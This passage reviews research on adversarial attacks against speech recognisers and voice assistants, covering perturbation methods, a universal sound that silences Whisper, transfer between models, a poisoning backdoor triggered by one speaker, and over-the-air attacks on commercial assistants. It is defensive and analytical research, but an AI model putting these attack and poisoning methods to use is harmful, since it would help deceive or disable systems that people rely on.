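An attacker may simply want the system to stop working, and tests by Żelasko and colleagues show how much easier this is than controlling the output. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks were usually uninteresting, since making a recogniser write "sentense" for "sentence" does little for an attacker. All the attacks Żelasko and colleagues tested had full access to the recogniser and aimed for a target phrase about as long as the original. The one-step and seven-step attacks were the two whose target WER stayed near 100 per cent, but they still did a great deal of damage. The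 table gives the ground-truth WER, in per cent, as the limit on the change to each sample rises.

| Limit on each sample | DeepSpeech 2, one step | DeepSpeech 2, seven steps | Espresso, one step | Espresso, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 10.9 | 10.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.0001 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.001 | 34.6 | 46.4 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 77.9 | 97.5 | 65.3 | 22.6 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 111.5 | 108.0 | 97.3 |
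| 0.2 | 99.8 | 111.1 | 105.0 | 139.3 |

As expected, attacks with more steps did more damage to DeepSpeech 2. But seven steps did less damage than one to Espresso, the sequence-to-sequence recogniser, over most of the range of limits. At a limit of 0.01, the difference was more than 40 percentage points.

Żelasko and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training method that discourages a model from being completely certain of its answers. They retrained Espresso without it, and the order reversed. At the same limit, one step now gave a WER of 22.2 per cent and seven steps gave 58.6. Label smoothing had therefore protected Espresso against the seven-step attack but made it more vulnerable to the one-step attack. It offered no real protection against the strongest attack, which uses the masking method of Qin and colleagues and many more steps. That attack reached a target WER of 4.0 per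 cent with label smoothing and 5.8 per cent without it. A recogniser that resists an attack with few steps may therefore still be vulnerable to one with many more.

### One sound for every recording

All the perturbations so far were made for one particular recording. For a universal perturbation, the attacker adds up the loss over many recordings and looks for a single sound that reduces the total. If the sound comes before the speech, the targeted objective becomes

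minimise Σ_j L(δ ⊕ x_j, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ⊕ joins two pieces of audio and x_j is the j-th recording. The target t must be the same for every recording, and an empty transcript is a convenient choice.

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used this approach against Whisper. Whisper's decoder ends every transcript with a special marker, and if this marker comes first, the transcript is empty. With full access to the model, the researchers looked for a 0.64-second sound that made the marker the most probable first output. They developed one sound for each of eight versions of Whisper, using one part of LibriSpeech, and tested it on another.

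The sounds left the transcript empty for between 97.8 and 99.7 per cent of the test recordings, depending on the version. The average transcript shrank from almost 18 words to less than one. A random sound of the same kind had no effect. The few recordings that still produced text were mostly long ones, and the attack deleted many of their words without changing the others much. The sounds also left the transcript empty for more than 92 per cent of recordings from TED talks, BBC television and Common Voice, none of which the researchers had used to develop the attack.

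The attack exploits Whisper's sequence-to-sequence decoder, which produces an empty transcript if it wrongly stops at the first step. The adversarial sound can therefore end before the speaker has said a word. In a CTC recogniser, every frame gets its own label, so an attacker who wants an empty transcript must suppress the letters throughout the recording.

The results were less consistent when Raina and colleagues asked Whisper to translate speech into English instead of transcribing it. The sound for the smallest multilingual version still silenced at least 94 per cent of recordings in French, German, Russian and Korean, but the rate for the medium version ranged from 10.5 per cent for French to 50.7 per cent for German. The success of a sound that works on almost any speaker can therefore still depend on the task the attacker designed it for.

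The attack also depends heavily on the model. Sounds developed on the tiny or medium version silenced none of the recordings when tried on other versions. Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because the end marker has no natural sound. Different versions of Whisper represent a spoken word such as "boy" in similar ways because they all learned from recordings of people saying it, but nobody pronounces the marker. Each version represents the marker in its own arbitrary way, so the attack must be developed again for each one. Developing one sound on several versions together helped a little. One such sound silenced over 98 per cent of recordings on both the tiny and base English versions, but had no effect on the small version, even though it had been developed on that version too.

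### Attacking speech as it happens

An attacker can use a universal sound without knowing what the speaker will say, but the sound can't adapt to the speech. Xie and colleagues tried to adapt their perturbation to live speech. Their system uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the next words from the recogniser's partial transcript of the first few seconds. A separate network turns the audio and the text into three seconds of noise, which the attacker adds to the speech that follows. The researchers trained this network with full access to wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that uses CTC.

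At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the attack raised the corpus word error rate from 2.05 to 35.63 per cent, while white noise of the same length changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points. The increase therefore depends on the shape of the perturbation and not just its loudness. A version of the system that received the audio but no text reached 15.15 per cent.

These figures assume that the system responds instantly, but Xie and colleagues found that producing the noise took 0.6 seconds on average. When they allowed a delay of half a second, the WER in the same setting fell to 16.26 per cent; with a full second, it was 18.89 per cent. The best result with any delay was 21.17 per cent, after three seconds of listening. In that setting, the version without text reached 19.46 per cent, and a universal perturbation, which needs no listening or computing, reached 18.52 per cent. So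 on the hardware they used, predicting the speaker's words gives only a small advantage.

It is also unclear why the language model's prediction helps. The researchers replaced it with the recogniser's own transcript of the words to come. If the attack depended on accurate prediction, this should have made it stronger, but the WER fell from 35.63 to 23.53 per cent. They conclude that the network benefits from having text, whether or not the text matches what the speaker says next.

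They also report that their system beat projected gradient descent, which reached only 17.01 per cent despite having access to the whole recording. But an attack with full information could in principle find any perturbation that the live system finds. The low score therefore suggests that the gradient descent search stopped too early or got stuck, and it doesn't show the most damage that three seconds of noise at this level can do.

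### Transfer between recognisers and the role of context

A black-box attacker may develop a perturbation on a substitute recogniser and hope that it transfers to the target. Xie and colleagues tested this with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which both work directly on the waveform and use CTC. Perturbations developed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from about 2 per cent to between 5 and 19 per cent, averaging 11.3 per cent over twelve settings. Perturbations developed on HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 an average WER of 8.4 per cent. Transfer was therefore partial. A universal perturbation developed on wav2vec 2.0 did nearly as well on HuBERT, with a WER of 8.5 per cent.

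The attack had almost no effect on Whisper-small. The model's WER was about 4 per cent on clean audio and between 4.1 and 4.9 per cent with the perturbations from wav2vec 2.0. Within the three attacked seconds, the median WER was zero. The WER also stayed at or below 5.31 per cent with perturbations developed on HuBERT, with the universal perturbation, and with the version of the attack that knew the coming words.

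One explanation is that Whisper's decoder uses context. Suppose a burst of noise covers "lights" in "turn the kitchen lights off". A CTC decoder labels the frames one by one from the encoder's output, which may be badly corrupted for this word. Whisper's decoder can also use the words it has already produced, and its encoder processes the clean speech on both sides of the noise. "Lights" is likely in that position, so the decoder may recover it from weak evidence.

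This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of other differences. Whisper also takes frequency bands as input instead of the raw waveform, and it learned from about 680,000 hours of speech, whereas LibriSpeech has about 1,000. Xie and colleagues also mention these factors but did not test them one at a time.

Results from Żelasko and colleagues suggest that a decoder that uses context is not enough to protect a system from attack. They developed their strongest attack on DeepSpeech 2, which uses CTC, then ran the altered recordings through Espresso, whose decoder uses context as Whisper's does. Espresso's WER rose from 4.4 to 17.9 per cent, though it did not produce the attacker's phrases. Espresso was trained only on LibriSpeech, so Whisper's much larger training set may explain a good part of Whisper's resistance. The comparison isn't exact, because this perturbation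 covered the whole recording, while the burst used by Xie and colleagues lasted three seconds.

Loud perturbations can also make an attack seem to transfer better than it does. Żelasko and colleagues suggest that loudness may explain why their attack on Espresso also seriously disrupted DeepSpeech 2. Its maximum amplitude started at 0.75, compared with 0.01 for the attack on DeepSpeech 2. When they limited the one-step attack to 0.001, perturbations made for Espresso raised DeepSpeech 2's WER only from 10.9 to 15.1 per cent, while those made for DeepSpeech 2 raised it to 34.6 per cent.

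A decoder with context gives little protection once the attacker has access to the model. Lingvo, Espresso and Whisper all have one, and white-box attacks controlled or silenced all three. In the muting attack, context even helps the attacker, because everything the decoder produces depends on its first output. Perturbations made for other models failed on Whisper-small, which is reassuring for someone whose attacker doesn't know which recogniser they use. But this doesn't show that Whisper is hard to attack directly, and Xie and colleagues leave that test to future work.

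### Hidden models and newer recognisers

Other black-box attacks query the recogniser itself. An early example, in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), tried to make DeepSpeech output a chosen two-word phrase. It succeeded in 35 per cent of trials, while white-box attacks succeeded every time, even with whole sentences. To calculate the CTC loss, the 2018 attack needed the recogniser's probabilities as well as its transcript, and many services don't reveal those probabilities.

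Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025), in *Decoding Deception*, assumed an attacker who sees only the transcript. Their attack makes small changes to the sound and keeps those that move the transcript's meaning away from the original, as measured by a separate language model. They counted an attempt as successful when the WER reached 50 per cent, and report that every attempt on Whisper succeeded. In one example, "He knows them both" became "He lives in the gulf".

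The SNR was only about 4 decibels, so the perturbation had 40 per cent as much energy as the speech, about 40 times the relative energy that Xie and colleagues allowed. A listener would clearly hear a perturbation that strong, and ordinary noise at that level can also cause errors.

The same study includes white-box tests on more recent recognisers. With a one-step attack and a limit of 0.03, the WER rose from 5.6 to 26.7 per cent for Whisper-tiny, but only from 2.1 to 6.4 per cent for Distil-Whisper large-v3, a larger and more accurate model. At a limit of 0.06, the WER reached 64.8 and 37.7 per cent respectively.

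The loudness of these perturbations is less certain. For Whisper-tiny, Aravindhan G and colleagues report an SNR of 34.8 decibels at a limit of 0.001 and 14.8 at 0.06. A perturbation 60 times larger should lower the SNR by about 36 decibels (20 log₁₀ 60), not 20. Another set of results in the same study does follow this rule. For wav2vec, it gives an SNR of 6.0 decibels at the limit where the first set gives 21.6. The more damaging perturbations were therefore probably much louder than the reported figures suggest. At the quietest setting, 34.8 decibels, Whisper-tiny's WER rose only from 5.60 to 5.66 per cent, which hardly supports the study's description of subtle perturbations at 35 decibels as "impactful".

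Some of the paper's examples are still worrying. Attacks using repeated steps and full access to Distil-Whisper large-v3 changed "Okay google, call 911" to the same command with 999, and "Okay Google, open Youtube" to a request to uninstall YouTube. The paper gives no success rate for targeted attacks, so the examples show only that such attacks are possible on this model.

Aravindhan G and colleagues also examined poisoning. They altered recordings with the one-step method and report a "poisoned" figure for Whisper that rises from 23 to 85 as the perturbations get larger. The meaning of this figure is unclear. In part of their discussion they treat it as the share of the data they altered, but elsewhere they give that share as 15 to 60 per cent. If it is instead the WER after training on the altered data, the damage was severe, but they don't describe the training in enough detail to confirm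 this.

The researchers ran all of these recognisers themselves, so none of the results directly measures a commercial assistant. Nor did they test the newer attacks in a real room. Raina and colleagues joined their muting sound to the speech digitally, and Xie and colleagues leave playback through a loudspeaker to later work. The muting sound doesn't have to line up with the speech, which would help in a room. But its maximum amplitude is only 0.02, and Raina and colleagues warn that background noise could contaminate a sound that is too faint.

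## How transcript errors become understanding errors

The text model in a two-stage system receives no audio. If it receives only the recogniser's best transcript, a wrong word has the same effect whether traffic noise or an attacker caused it. An attack on the recogniser can therefore change the system's understanding only by changing the transcript. The harm depends on which words change and how the text model uses them.

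### What happens to a wrong word

*Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) gives examples from a system that answered questions about air travel. Its text model assigned each request to one of six tasks, which correspond to intents, and filled slots such as the departure city. In "find me a flight that flies from Memphis to Tacoma", the recogniser replaced "that flies" with "the flights". The WER was 20 per cent, but the text model still interpreted the request correctly. The model used words like "that flies" mainly to work out which slot came next, so it could still interpret a request correctly as long as the wrong words didn't point to a different slot.

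Errors in the details themselves did more damage. "Alaska airlines" came out as "last the airlines", which left the text model without the airline's name. In another request, "New York City area" became "New York City Arizona", and the text model added Arizona as a slot. Such errors can leave the intent intact, but this text model also used the slots to identify the task, so a damaged slot could make it misinterpret the whole request.

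An error changes the intent more directly when it affects a word that distinguishes one action from another, such as "off" in the kitchen command. In the 2003 study, every slot also counts as wrong when the task is wrong.

The type of error matters too. Feng and colleagues sorted the recognition errors in their film reviews into four types and measured how much each reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used text model. BERT lost the least accuracy when the recogniser ran neighbouring words together, as in "Stanford" for "stand for". The most common error was the substitution of a similar-sounding word, such as "jumped" for "dropped". This is hard to detect from the text alone, because the new sentence may still make sense.

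An empty transcript, like those the muting attack on Whisper produced, removes the intent and all the slots. The consequences depend on the rest of the software. An assistant may ask the speaker to repeat the command, or do nothing. A text model with no label for "no request" must still output an intent, and will output the same one for every empty transcript. Software that searches transcripts for banned words will find none and let the recording through. WER is 100 per cent in all these cases, but the harm may range from a few seconds' delay for someone controlling a lamp to banned speech being posted undetected.

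### One wrong word in ten

The request for a flight from Memphis to Tacoma has ten words. Suppose that changing either city name spoils the meaning, and that changing any of the other eight words does no harm. If the recogniser gets exactly one word wrong, the WER is 10 per cent, and an error equally likely to fall on any word spoils the meaning 20 per cent of the time. An attacker who can choose where the error falls can target a city name and spoil the meaning every time, with the same WER.

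For a command of N words with m decisive words and k errors in random places, the probability of spoiling the meaning is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b words from a. In the Memphis request, two random errors spoil the meaning 38 per cent of the time, three do so 53 per cent of the time, and eight do so 98 per cent of the time. Placement therefore matters most when the WER is low. An attacker who can get eight words in ten wrong hardly needs to aim. In principle the meaning could survive even then, if all eight errors fell on the harmless words.

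Real speech does not satisfy several of the model's assumptions. Whether an error is harmless depends on the new word as well as the one it replaces. Replacing "from" with "to" might confuse the direction of the journey, although "from" is not on the list of decisive words. Errors also tend to cluster, because a burst of noise can cover several words and one wrong word can lead a decoder to produce another. If two errors always fall on neighbouring words, they hit a city name in three of the nine possible positions, or 33 per cent of the time instead of 38.

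Ordinary errors are also more likely to fall on some words than others. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) examined recordings of people describing a picture, a task doctors use when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. The WER was 33.9 per cent overall but only 14.3 per cent for words naming things in the picture. These keywords were easier to recognise because they were common in the recogniser's training data and most had more syllables than words such as "the". If the two city names had the same advantage, a single error would spoil the Memphis request only about 8 per cent of the time. However, the figures come from recordings that the study classes as robust to recognition errors, so they may overstate how accurately recognisers usually transcribe keywords.

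In other settings, the words that matter most may be the most likely to be misrecognized. The name of a small town or a friend is often rare in the training data, and a request to call a friend is useless without the name. So the 20 per cent figure could be too high or too low for ordinary errors, depending on the subject and vocabulary.

The figure for deliberate placement is based on an attacker who knows which words matter and can control the recogniser's transcript. Carlini and Wagner had that control over DeepSpeech, using digital audio and full access to the model, but an untargeted attacker does not.

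### Three recognisers and three sets of commands

In *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding*, Avila, Rezagholizadeh and Xing (2023) measured how ordinary recognition errors affect the understanding of spoken commands. They trained BERT and a related text model, RoBERTa, on correct transcripts, then replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the test transcripts with a recogniser's output. The recognisers were two commercial services, from Google and Wit, and CMU Sphinx, an older open-source system from Carnegie Mellon University.

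The commands came from Fluent Speech Commands, SLURP, and SNIPS. SNIPS contains about 3,000 requests to smart lights, with a vocabulary of roughly 400 words. The table shows BERT's F1 score, in per cent, when all the transcripts are correct and when they all come from one recogniser. RoBERTa's scores were within three points of these.

| Test | Correct transcripts | Google | Wit | CMU Sphinx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
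| Fluent Speech Commands, 31 intents | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 50.1 |
| SNIPS, 6 intents | 98.3 | 93.1 | 89.3 | 53.4 |
| SLURP, 18 scenarios | 92.1 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 38.7 |
| SLURP, 56 actions | 90.2 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 36.1 |
| SLURP, 101 intents | 86.4 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 30.9 |

The choice of recogniser mattered much more than the choice of text model. BERT lost 3 to 11 points with either commercial service and 45 to 56 with Sphinx. Some of the mistakes in the table were not caused by speech recognition, since BERT scored only 86.4 per cent on SLURP's intents when working from fully correct transcripts.

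The intermediate results add little to this. The experiment mixed whole transcripts, so each score should be close to a weighted average of the scores for correct and recognised text. On Fluent Speech Commands, with 60 per cent of the transcripts from Sphinx, this average is 70.1, and the measured score was 69.5. The steady decline therefore shows the effect of passing more commands through a poor recogniser. A stronger attack would change the number of errors within each command, and these results do not show the effect of that.

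Scores fell more on SLURP than on Fluent Speech Commands with all three recognisers. SLURP's recordings also had the highest WER, so the larger losses could reflect more word errors, finer distinctions between requests, or both. The three SLURP tests help separate these causes because they use the same recordings and transcripts. With Google's transcripts, BERT lost 7.6 points on the 18 scenarios, 10.4 on the 56 actions and 8.9 on the 101 intents. With Sphinx's, it lost between 53 and 56 points on all three. The number of possible labels therefore made only a small difference here, and the additional word errors probably explain more of SLURP's losses.

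The recordings still contained much of the meaning that the Sphinx transcripts had lost. Avila and colleagues also trained an end-to-end system, which scored 95.2 per cent on Fluent Speech Commands using the sound alone. Combining that system with the text model gave 93.3 per cent on Sphinx transcripts, compared with 50.1 per cent for the text model by itself. The advantage was smaller on SLURP's intents, where the end-to-end system scored 50.1 per cent, better than BERT with Sphinx's transcripts but much worse than BERT with Google's.

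### Why some tasks lose more than others

ASR-GLUE includes tasks that depend on language in different ways, so it gives a better idea of which kinds of understanding are fragile. Feng and colleagues gave BERT both the written sentences and the transcripts that their own recogniser produced from the recordings. They also asked people to do the same tasks by listening to the audio. The table shows the results at the highest noise level. Scores are percentages, except for the similarity scores, which are correlations multiplied by 100.

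| Task | WER | BERT, correct text | BERT, transcripts | Points lost | People listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 34.9 | 92.2 | 80.8 | 11 | 86.2 |
| Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 37.9 | 90.7 | 77.1 | 14 | 83.7 |
| Does one statement follow from another? (general) | 47.0 | 68.9 | 52.9 | 16 | 63.1 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 27.5 | 87.2 | 67.8 | 19 | 77.6 |
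| How similar are two sentences? | 28.5 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 27 | 85.4 |
| Does one statement follow from another? (science) | 34.0 | 94.7 | 62.4 | 32 | 90.1 |

The film reviews and the science statements had almost the same WER, but BERT lost nearly three times as many points on the science task. One likely reason is that the reviews are more redundant. A review that calls a film warm, funny and engaging is still positive if the recogniser loses one of the adjectives. A text model has to match particular terms across two scientific statements to decide whether one follows from the other, and an error in either statement can prevent the match. Scientific terms are also rarer than words of praise, so they may be harder to recognise.

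This explanation is only partly satisfactory. Deciding whether a sentence answers a question also requires comparing two texts, yet BERT's score on that task fell only 14 points despite a higher WER. Perhaps the question and the sentence share enough words for BERT to match them even when some are mistranscribed. Redundancy would then matter more than the number of inputs.

The starting score also affects the size of the drop. The general version of the statement task had the highest WER, but BERT's score on it fell by only 16 points, from 68.9 to 52.9 per cent. The drop looks moderate in the table, but if the two answers were equally common, the final score is little better than guessing.

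People did better than BERT on every task at this noise level. On the science statements, their accuracy fell only from 90.8 to 90.1 per cent between the lowest and highest noise levels, while BERT's fell from 75.3 to 62.4, so the recordings kept most of their meaning despite the noise. When Feng and colleagues added noisy transcripts to BERT's training data, its score rose from 62.4 to 78.6 per cent with no change to the recogniser. About half of the original 32-point loss therefore came from BERT's inexperience with such errors rather than from information missing from the transcripts.

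A better recogniser also helped. On the similarity task, replacing the researchers' recogniser with Google's raised BERT's score at the highest noise level from 63.9 to 82.2. But for a speaker with a strong regional accent, the score still fell by about 15 per cent. The table's averages hide large differences between speakers. Even without added noise, the researchers' own recogniser had a WER of 11.5 per cent on film reviews read by one speaker and 38.4 per cent on the same reviews read by another.

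### When a worse transcript gives better understanding

BERT's score fell on every ASR-GLUE task each time the noise and WER rose. For a single recogniser and task, WER can therefore be a useful guide to how well a model will understand the transcripts. It is less reliable for comparing recognisers that make different kinds of errors.

Wang, Acero and Chelba demonstrated this by changing the language model that helped their recogniser choose between words. One version was an ordinary trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The other was the text-understanding model itself, adapted to work inside the recogniser. It specified which requests the travel system could handle and what kinds of details belonged in them. The researchers tested both on 469 requests, first with a commercial recogniser and then with one trained on similar recordings. All figures are percentages.

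| Source of the transcript | WER | Wrong task | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial recogniser, trigram model | 8.2 | 7.9 | 11.6 |
| Commercial recogniser, understanding model | 12.0 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Specially trained recogniser, trigram model | 6.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Specially trained recogniser, understanding model | 7.6 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Human transcription | – | 2.3 | 5.1 |

With the commercial recogniser, the understanding model raised WER by 46 per cent but still reduced both task and slot errors. Most of its mistakes were in phrases such as "that flies", which the text model largely did not need, and it preserved names and other details better. In terms of the ten-word calculation, it moved errors away from the decisive words, whereas an attacker would want to move errors onto them.

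The study has some limits as evidence against WER. The same understanding model helped choose the words and then interpreted them, so the two were likely to match well. The improvement in tasks with the commercial recogniser was only about 11 requests, although the second recogniser gave a similar result. The improvement in slots nearly disappeared when recognition was better. Without the smoothing that allows for unseen words, the understanding model had a WER of 9.2 per cent on the second recogniser and made more slot errors than the trigram model. The researchers conclude that slots follow WER more closely than tasks do when WER is low, because filling a slot depends more on the exact words.

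*Semantic Distance* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2021) also argues that WER is sometimes a poor guide to intent and slot accuracy. Both studies concern recognisers working normally, so they don't measure how far an attacker can exploit the difference between WER and understanding.

### Ordinary errors and errors under attack

Results for ordinary errors may not carry over to attacks, because at least one attack changes the kinds of errors as well as their number. Wang, Sun and Li (2023) found this in *Compensating Removed Frequency Components*, which studied spectrum reduction. This black-box attack splits speech into its component frequencies, deletes the weakest and puts the rest back together. People can still understand the result.

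The researchers deleted 85 per cent of the components in 1,680 recordings. DeepSpeech's WER rose from 21.7 per cent to 59.7 when they treated each phoneme separately, and to 79.4 when they treated each word as a unit. They then sorted the errors by hand. Among the clean recordings that DeepSpeech got wrong, 40 per cent contained an error in a rare word, as when "iguanas and alligators" became "quanta analogous". In another 25 per cent or so, DeepSpeech seemed to have relied too much on context, for example by writing "her" for "your". (A recording could contain several types of error.)

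Under attack, 74 per cent of the wrong transcripts contained a consonant error, such as "poor" for "pork", and 68 per cent a vowel error, such as "well" for "will". In 47 per cent, sounds moved from one word to the next, as when "tooth fairy" became "two theories". Rare-word errors made up a smaller share than before the attack, but DeepSpeech was no better at transcribing rare words. It often left them out, and these omissions did not count as rare-word errors.

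The much higher WER probably explains some of this change. A transcript with most of its words wrong is more likely to contain at least one consonant error and one vowel error, whatever caused them. A comparison with ordinary noise at the same WER would show how much of the difference is specific to the attack. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with the ASR-GLUE and SLURP figures. Errors in rare words mostly affect names and other slot values, but consonant and vowel errors can also affect short, common words such as "on" and "off", which often determine the intent.

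Attacks may also affect longer words than ordinary errors do. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021), which describes an untargeted attack on live speech, found that longer words were generally easier to disrupt, while some short ones, such as "held" and "often", were unaffected. In the picture descriptions, however, longer keywords were easier to recognise. If both findings hold more widely, ordinary errors tend to spare long words that carry much of the meaning, and this attack tends to disrupt them. The two studies used different recognisers and speech, so this is only a hypothesis. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which introduced the spectrum-reduction attack, found that the type of sound also matters, since altering a vowel took less distortion to fool a recogniser than altering other sounds.

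These attacks are all untargeted, so their errors fall wherever the recogniser is weakest. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested deliberate changes of meaning with a backdoor that activates when a particular person speaks. The attacker plants it by poisoning Whisper's training data. With two minutes of the target speaker's real voice, the backdoor suppressed the transcript in 90.2 per cent of trials. A version designed to change the meaning succeeded only 35.0 per cent of the time, even though the score ignored errors outside the targeted words. An unpoisoned Whisper scored 3.4 per cent on the same measure.

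These rates come from a poisoning attack, so they may not apply to perturbations used against a finished model. But the gap between them is a useful correction to the ten-word calculation, in which the attacker can choose where an error falls without added difficulty. A perturbation that changes only "Memphis" may be harder to find than one that makes the recogniser output nothing.

Very few studies attack a recogniser and then measure intent, slot or answer accuracy on the same audio. Xie and colleagues scored their attacks by WER and quantities derived from it. Wang, Sun and Li could not test whether their defence would help software that judges the meaning of harmful speech, because they had no suitable labelled recordings. Hussain and colleagues measured both answer accuracy and WER, but the fall in accuracy from 95.6 to 3.9 per cent was on questions about videos, while the WER came from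 Whisper's transcripts of audiobooks.

Without such measurements, the results for ordinary errors give only a rough estimate of an untargeted attack's effect on understanding. ASR-GLUE's losses of 11 to 32 points occurred at WERs of 27 to 47 per cent. An attack with the same WER could do more damage if it hits more of the decisive words, or less if its errors fall on words that don't affect the text model's output. At the 60 to 80 per cent WER of the spectrum-reduction attack, the ten-word calculation suggests that even random errors would spoil most short commands, so not knowing where the errors fall matters less.

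## From a false command to an executed action

An attacker who wants a voice assistant to unlock a door needs more than a wrong transcript. The assistant must also be listening and derive the intended request from the transcript, and that request must pass any checks and reach a service that can carry it out. An attack can fail at any of these stages, but some of them can also be attacked without altering any sound.

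### From wake word to action

*Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2020) describes how smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo process a command. The device itself listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa". When it detects one, it records what follows and sends the recording to the provider's cloud, where a recogniser transcribes it and a text model extracts the intent and slots. If a detail is missing, the assistant may ask for it. The cloud then passes the request to one of the provider's own functions or to an application from another company. To control a lamp, it contacts the lamp manufacturer's cloud, which relays the instruction to the lamp.

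An assistant may also ask the user to confirm a risky request. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* argues that voice controls can easily take ten extra seconds to do this, so attacks on them are likely to be less dangerous than attacks on self-driving cars. This is reasonable for purchases and door locks, but confirmation helps most when the owner is there to hear the question. If the room is empty, an attacker who can give the assistant a command through a loudspeaker may also be able to answer "yes".

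The transcript doesn't have to be perfect for the attack to work. For a recording x, the probability that the assistant carries out the attacker's action is

P(action | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · P(action | y)

where y stands for each possible transcript. Suppose an attacker's sound produces "turn the kitchen lights on" 60 per cent of the time, "turn a kitchen light on" 30 per cent of the time and something useless otherwise. If the assistant acts on either of the first two wordings 95 per cent of the time, the lights come on in about 86 per cent of trials, although only 60 per cent of the transcripts match the target. If the owner has never connected the kitchen lights to the assistant, the figure is zero, however good the transcripts are.

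Commercial assistants have accepted some slightly wrong commands and rejected others. In 2019, Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested such commands on Alexa in *Life after Speech Recognition*. Once a user had installed an application, Alexa's text model tolerated small errors, so it still understood "ask PayPal to checking my balance". It was much stricter about the name a user had to say to install an application, and "Pay-ple" did not work.

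Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, found a transcription error that did not lead to the intended action. Alexa often transcribed "loud" as "louder", so they created a test application called Louder and played requests for one called Loud. The recogniser made the error they wanted, but a later stage treated "louder" as a built-in Alexa command, so the assistant turned up the volume and never opened Louder.

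### Tests on commercial services and devices

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, attacked both cloud transcription services and complete assistants. Their ten main target commands included "call my wife", "open the door" and "turn off the light". The table gives the results and the success criterion for each test.

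| Test | Criterion for success | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cloud transcription services | transcript matches the command | 10 commands on each | 50 of 50 |
| Five assistants, through a loudspeaker | assistant recognises the command within three plays | 10 commands on each | 26 of 50 |
| Cortana, through a loudspeaker | assistant recognises the command | 60 commands | 43 of 60 |
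| Siri, through a loudspeaker | assistant recognises the command | 60 commands | 35 of 60 |
| Two speaker-verification services | service accepts the voice as the target speaker's | 10 recordings on each | 20 of 20 |

None of these criteria requires the assistant to carry out the command. The target phrases also contain no wake word, so an attacker would still have to get the device to listen.

The perfect score on the cloud services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek is less informative than it looks. The attack uses only the service's final transcript. It starts with synthetic speech that the service already transcribes as the command, then changes it step by step to sound more like a harmless recording, such as a song. It discards any change that alters the transcript, so it can hardly fail if the starting speech works. Five other attacks that relied only on the transcript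 also succeeded in all 50 trials.

The attacks differed in how audible the command remained. The new attack had an average SNR of 14.4 decibels, while the averages for the other five were between 6.2 and 8.5. In a separate test with 30 volunteers, the share who could make out more than half of a hidden command on first hearing rose from 3 per cent at 16 decibels to 44 per cent at 6. The new attack therefore made the command considerably harder to hear, but it needed up to 30,000 queries.

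Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and an assistant from iFlytek, without querying any of them while preparing the sound. They developed the sound on an open-source recogniser, blending features of the spoken command into music, and played it from about 15 centimetres away in a quiet laboratory.

The success rate averaged 52 per cent but varied widely between commands. "Call my wife", "play music" and "turn off the light" worked on all five assistants and account for 15 of the 26 successes. "Take a picture" and "make it warmer" failed on all five, and "open the door" worked on only one. Ten commands are too few to estimate the risk for a particular kind of action. Playing a sound repeatedly raised the success rate, which levelled off at 70 per cent after 17 plays, but someone nearby would be more likely to notice.

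Zheng and colleagues also tried simply mixing the spoken command into the music, at the lower SNR of 7 decibels. This worked in only 10 of 50 trials, and listeners heard talking every time. When 37 volunteers first heard the developed sounds that had fooled an assistant, they could make out more than half of the command only 6.4 per cent of the time. So the developed sounds did not get better results by making the command more obvious to people.

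The speaker-verification tests are relevant to assistants that check who is talking. The attacker had one recording of the victim and could query the service 10,000 times. But the researchers attacked transcription and speaker verification separately. To fool an assistant that uses both, an attacker would need a single sound that is transcribed as the intended command and passes as the owner's voice. Success on each task alone doesn't show that such a sound is as easy to find.

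### Sending a user to the wrong application

Amazon calls the applications that other companies write for Alexa "skills". In skill squatting, an attacker publishes a skill whose name the assistant is likely to confuse with that of a popular one. The victim speaks normally, and the attacker changes the set of names from which the assistant chooses without altering the sound. Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) note in *SkillFence* that Alexa switched on a skill automatically when a user asked for it by name, so the victim did not have to install anything.

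Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, measured how often this could happen on Alexa and Google Assistant. They randomly sampled 100 skills from each and used Amazon's and Google's speech synthesisers to say "open" followed by each skill's name. They also recorded five people saying the same commands, then played the audio to an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini from one foot away in a quiet room.

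| Result | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic commands misrecognised | 229 of 1,000 | 68 of 1,000 |
| Names misrecognised at least once, over both synthesisers | 59 of 200 | 18 of 200 |
| Names misrecognised every time, over both synthesisers | 34 of 200 | 11 of 200 |
| Human commands misrecognised, average per speaker | 90 of 200 | 19 of 200 |

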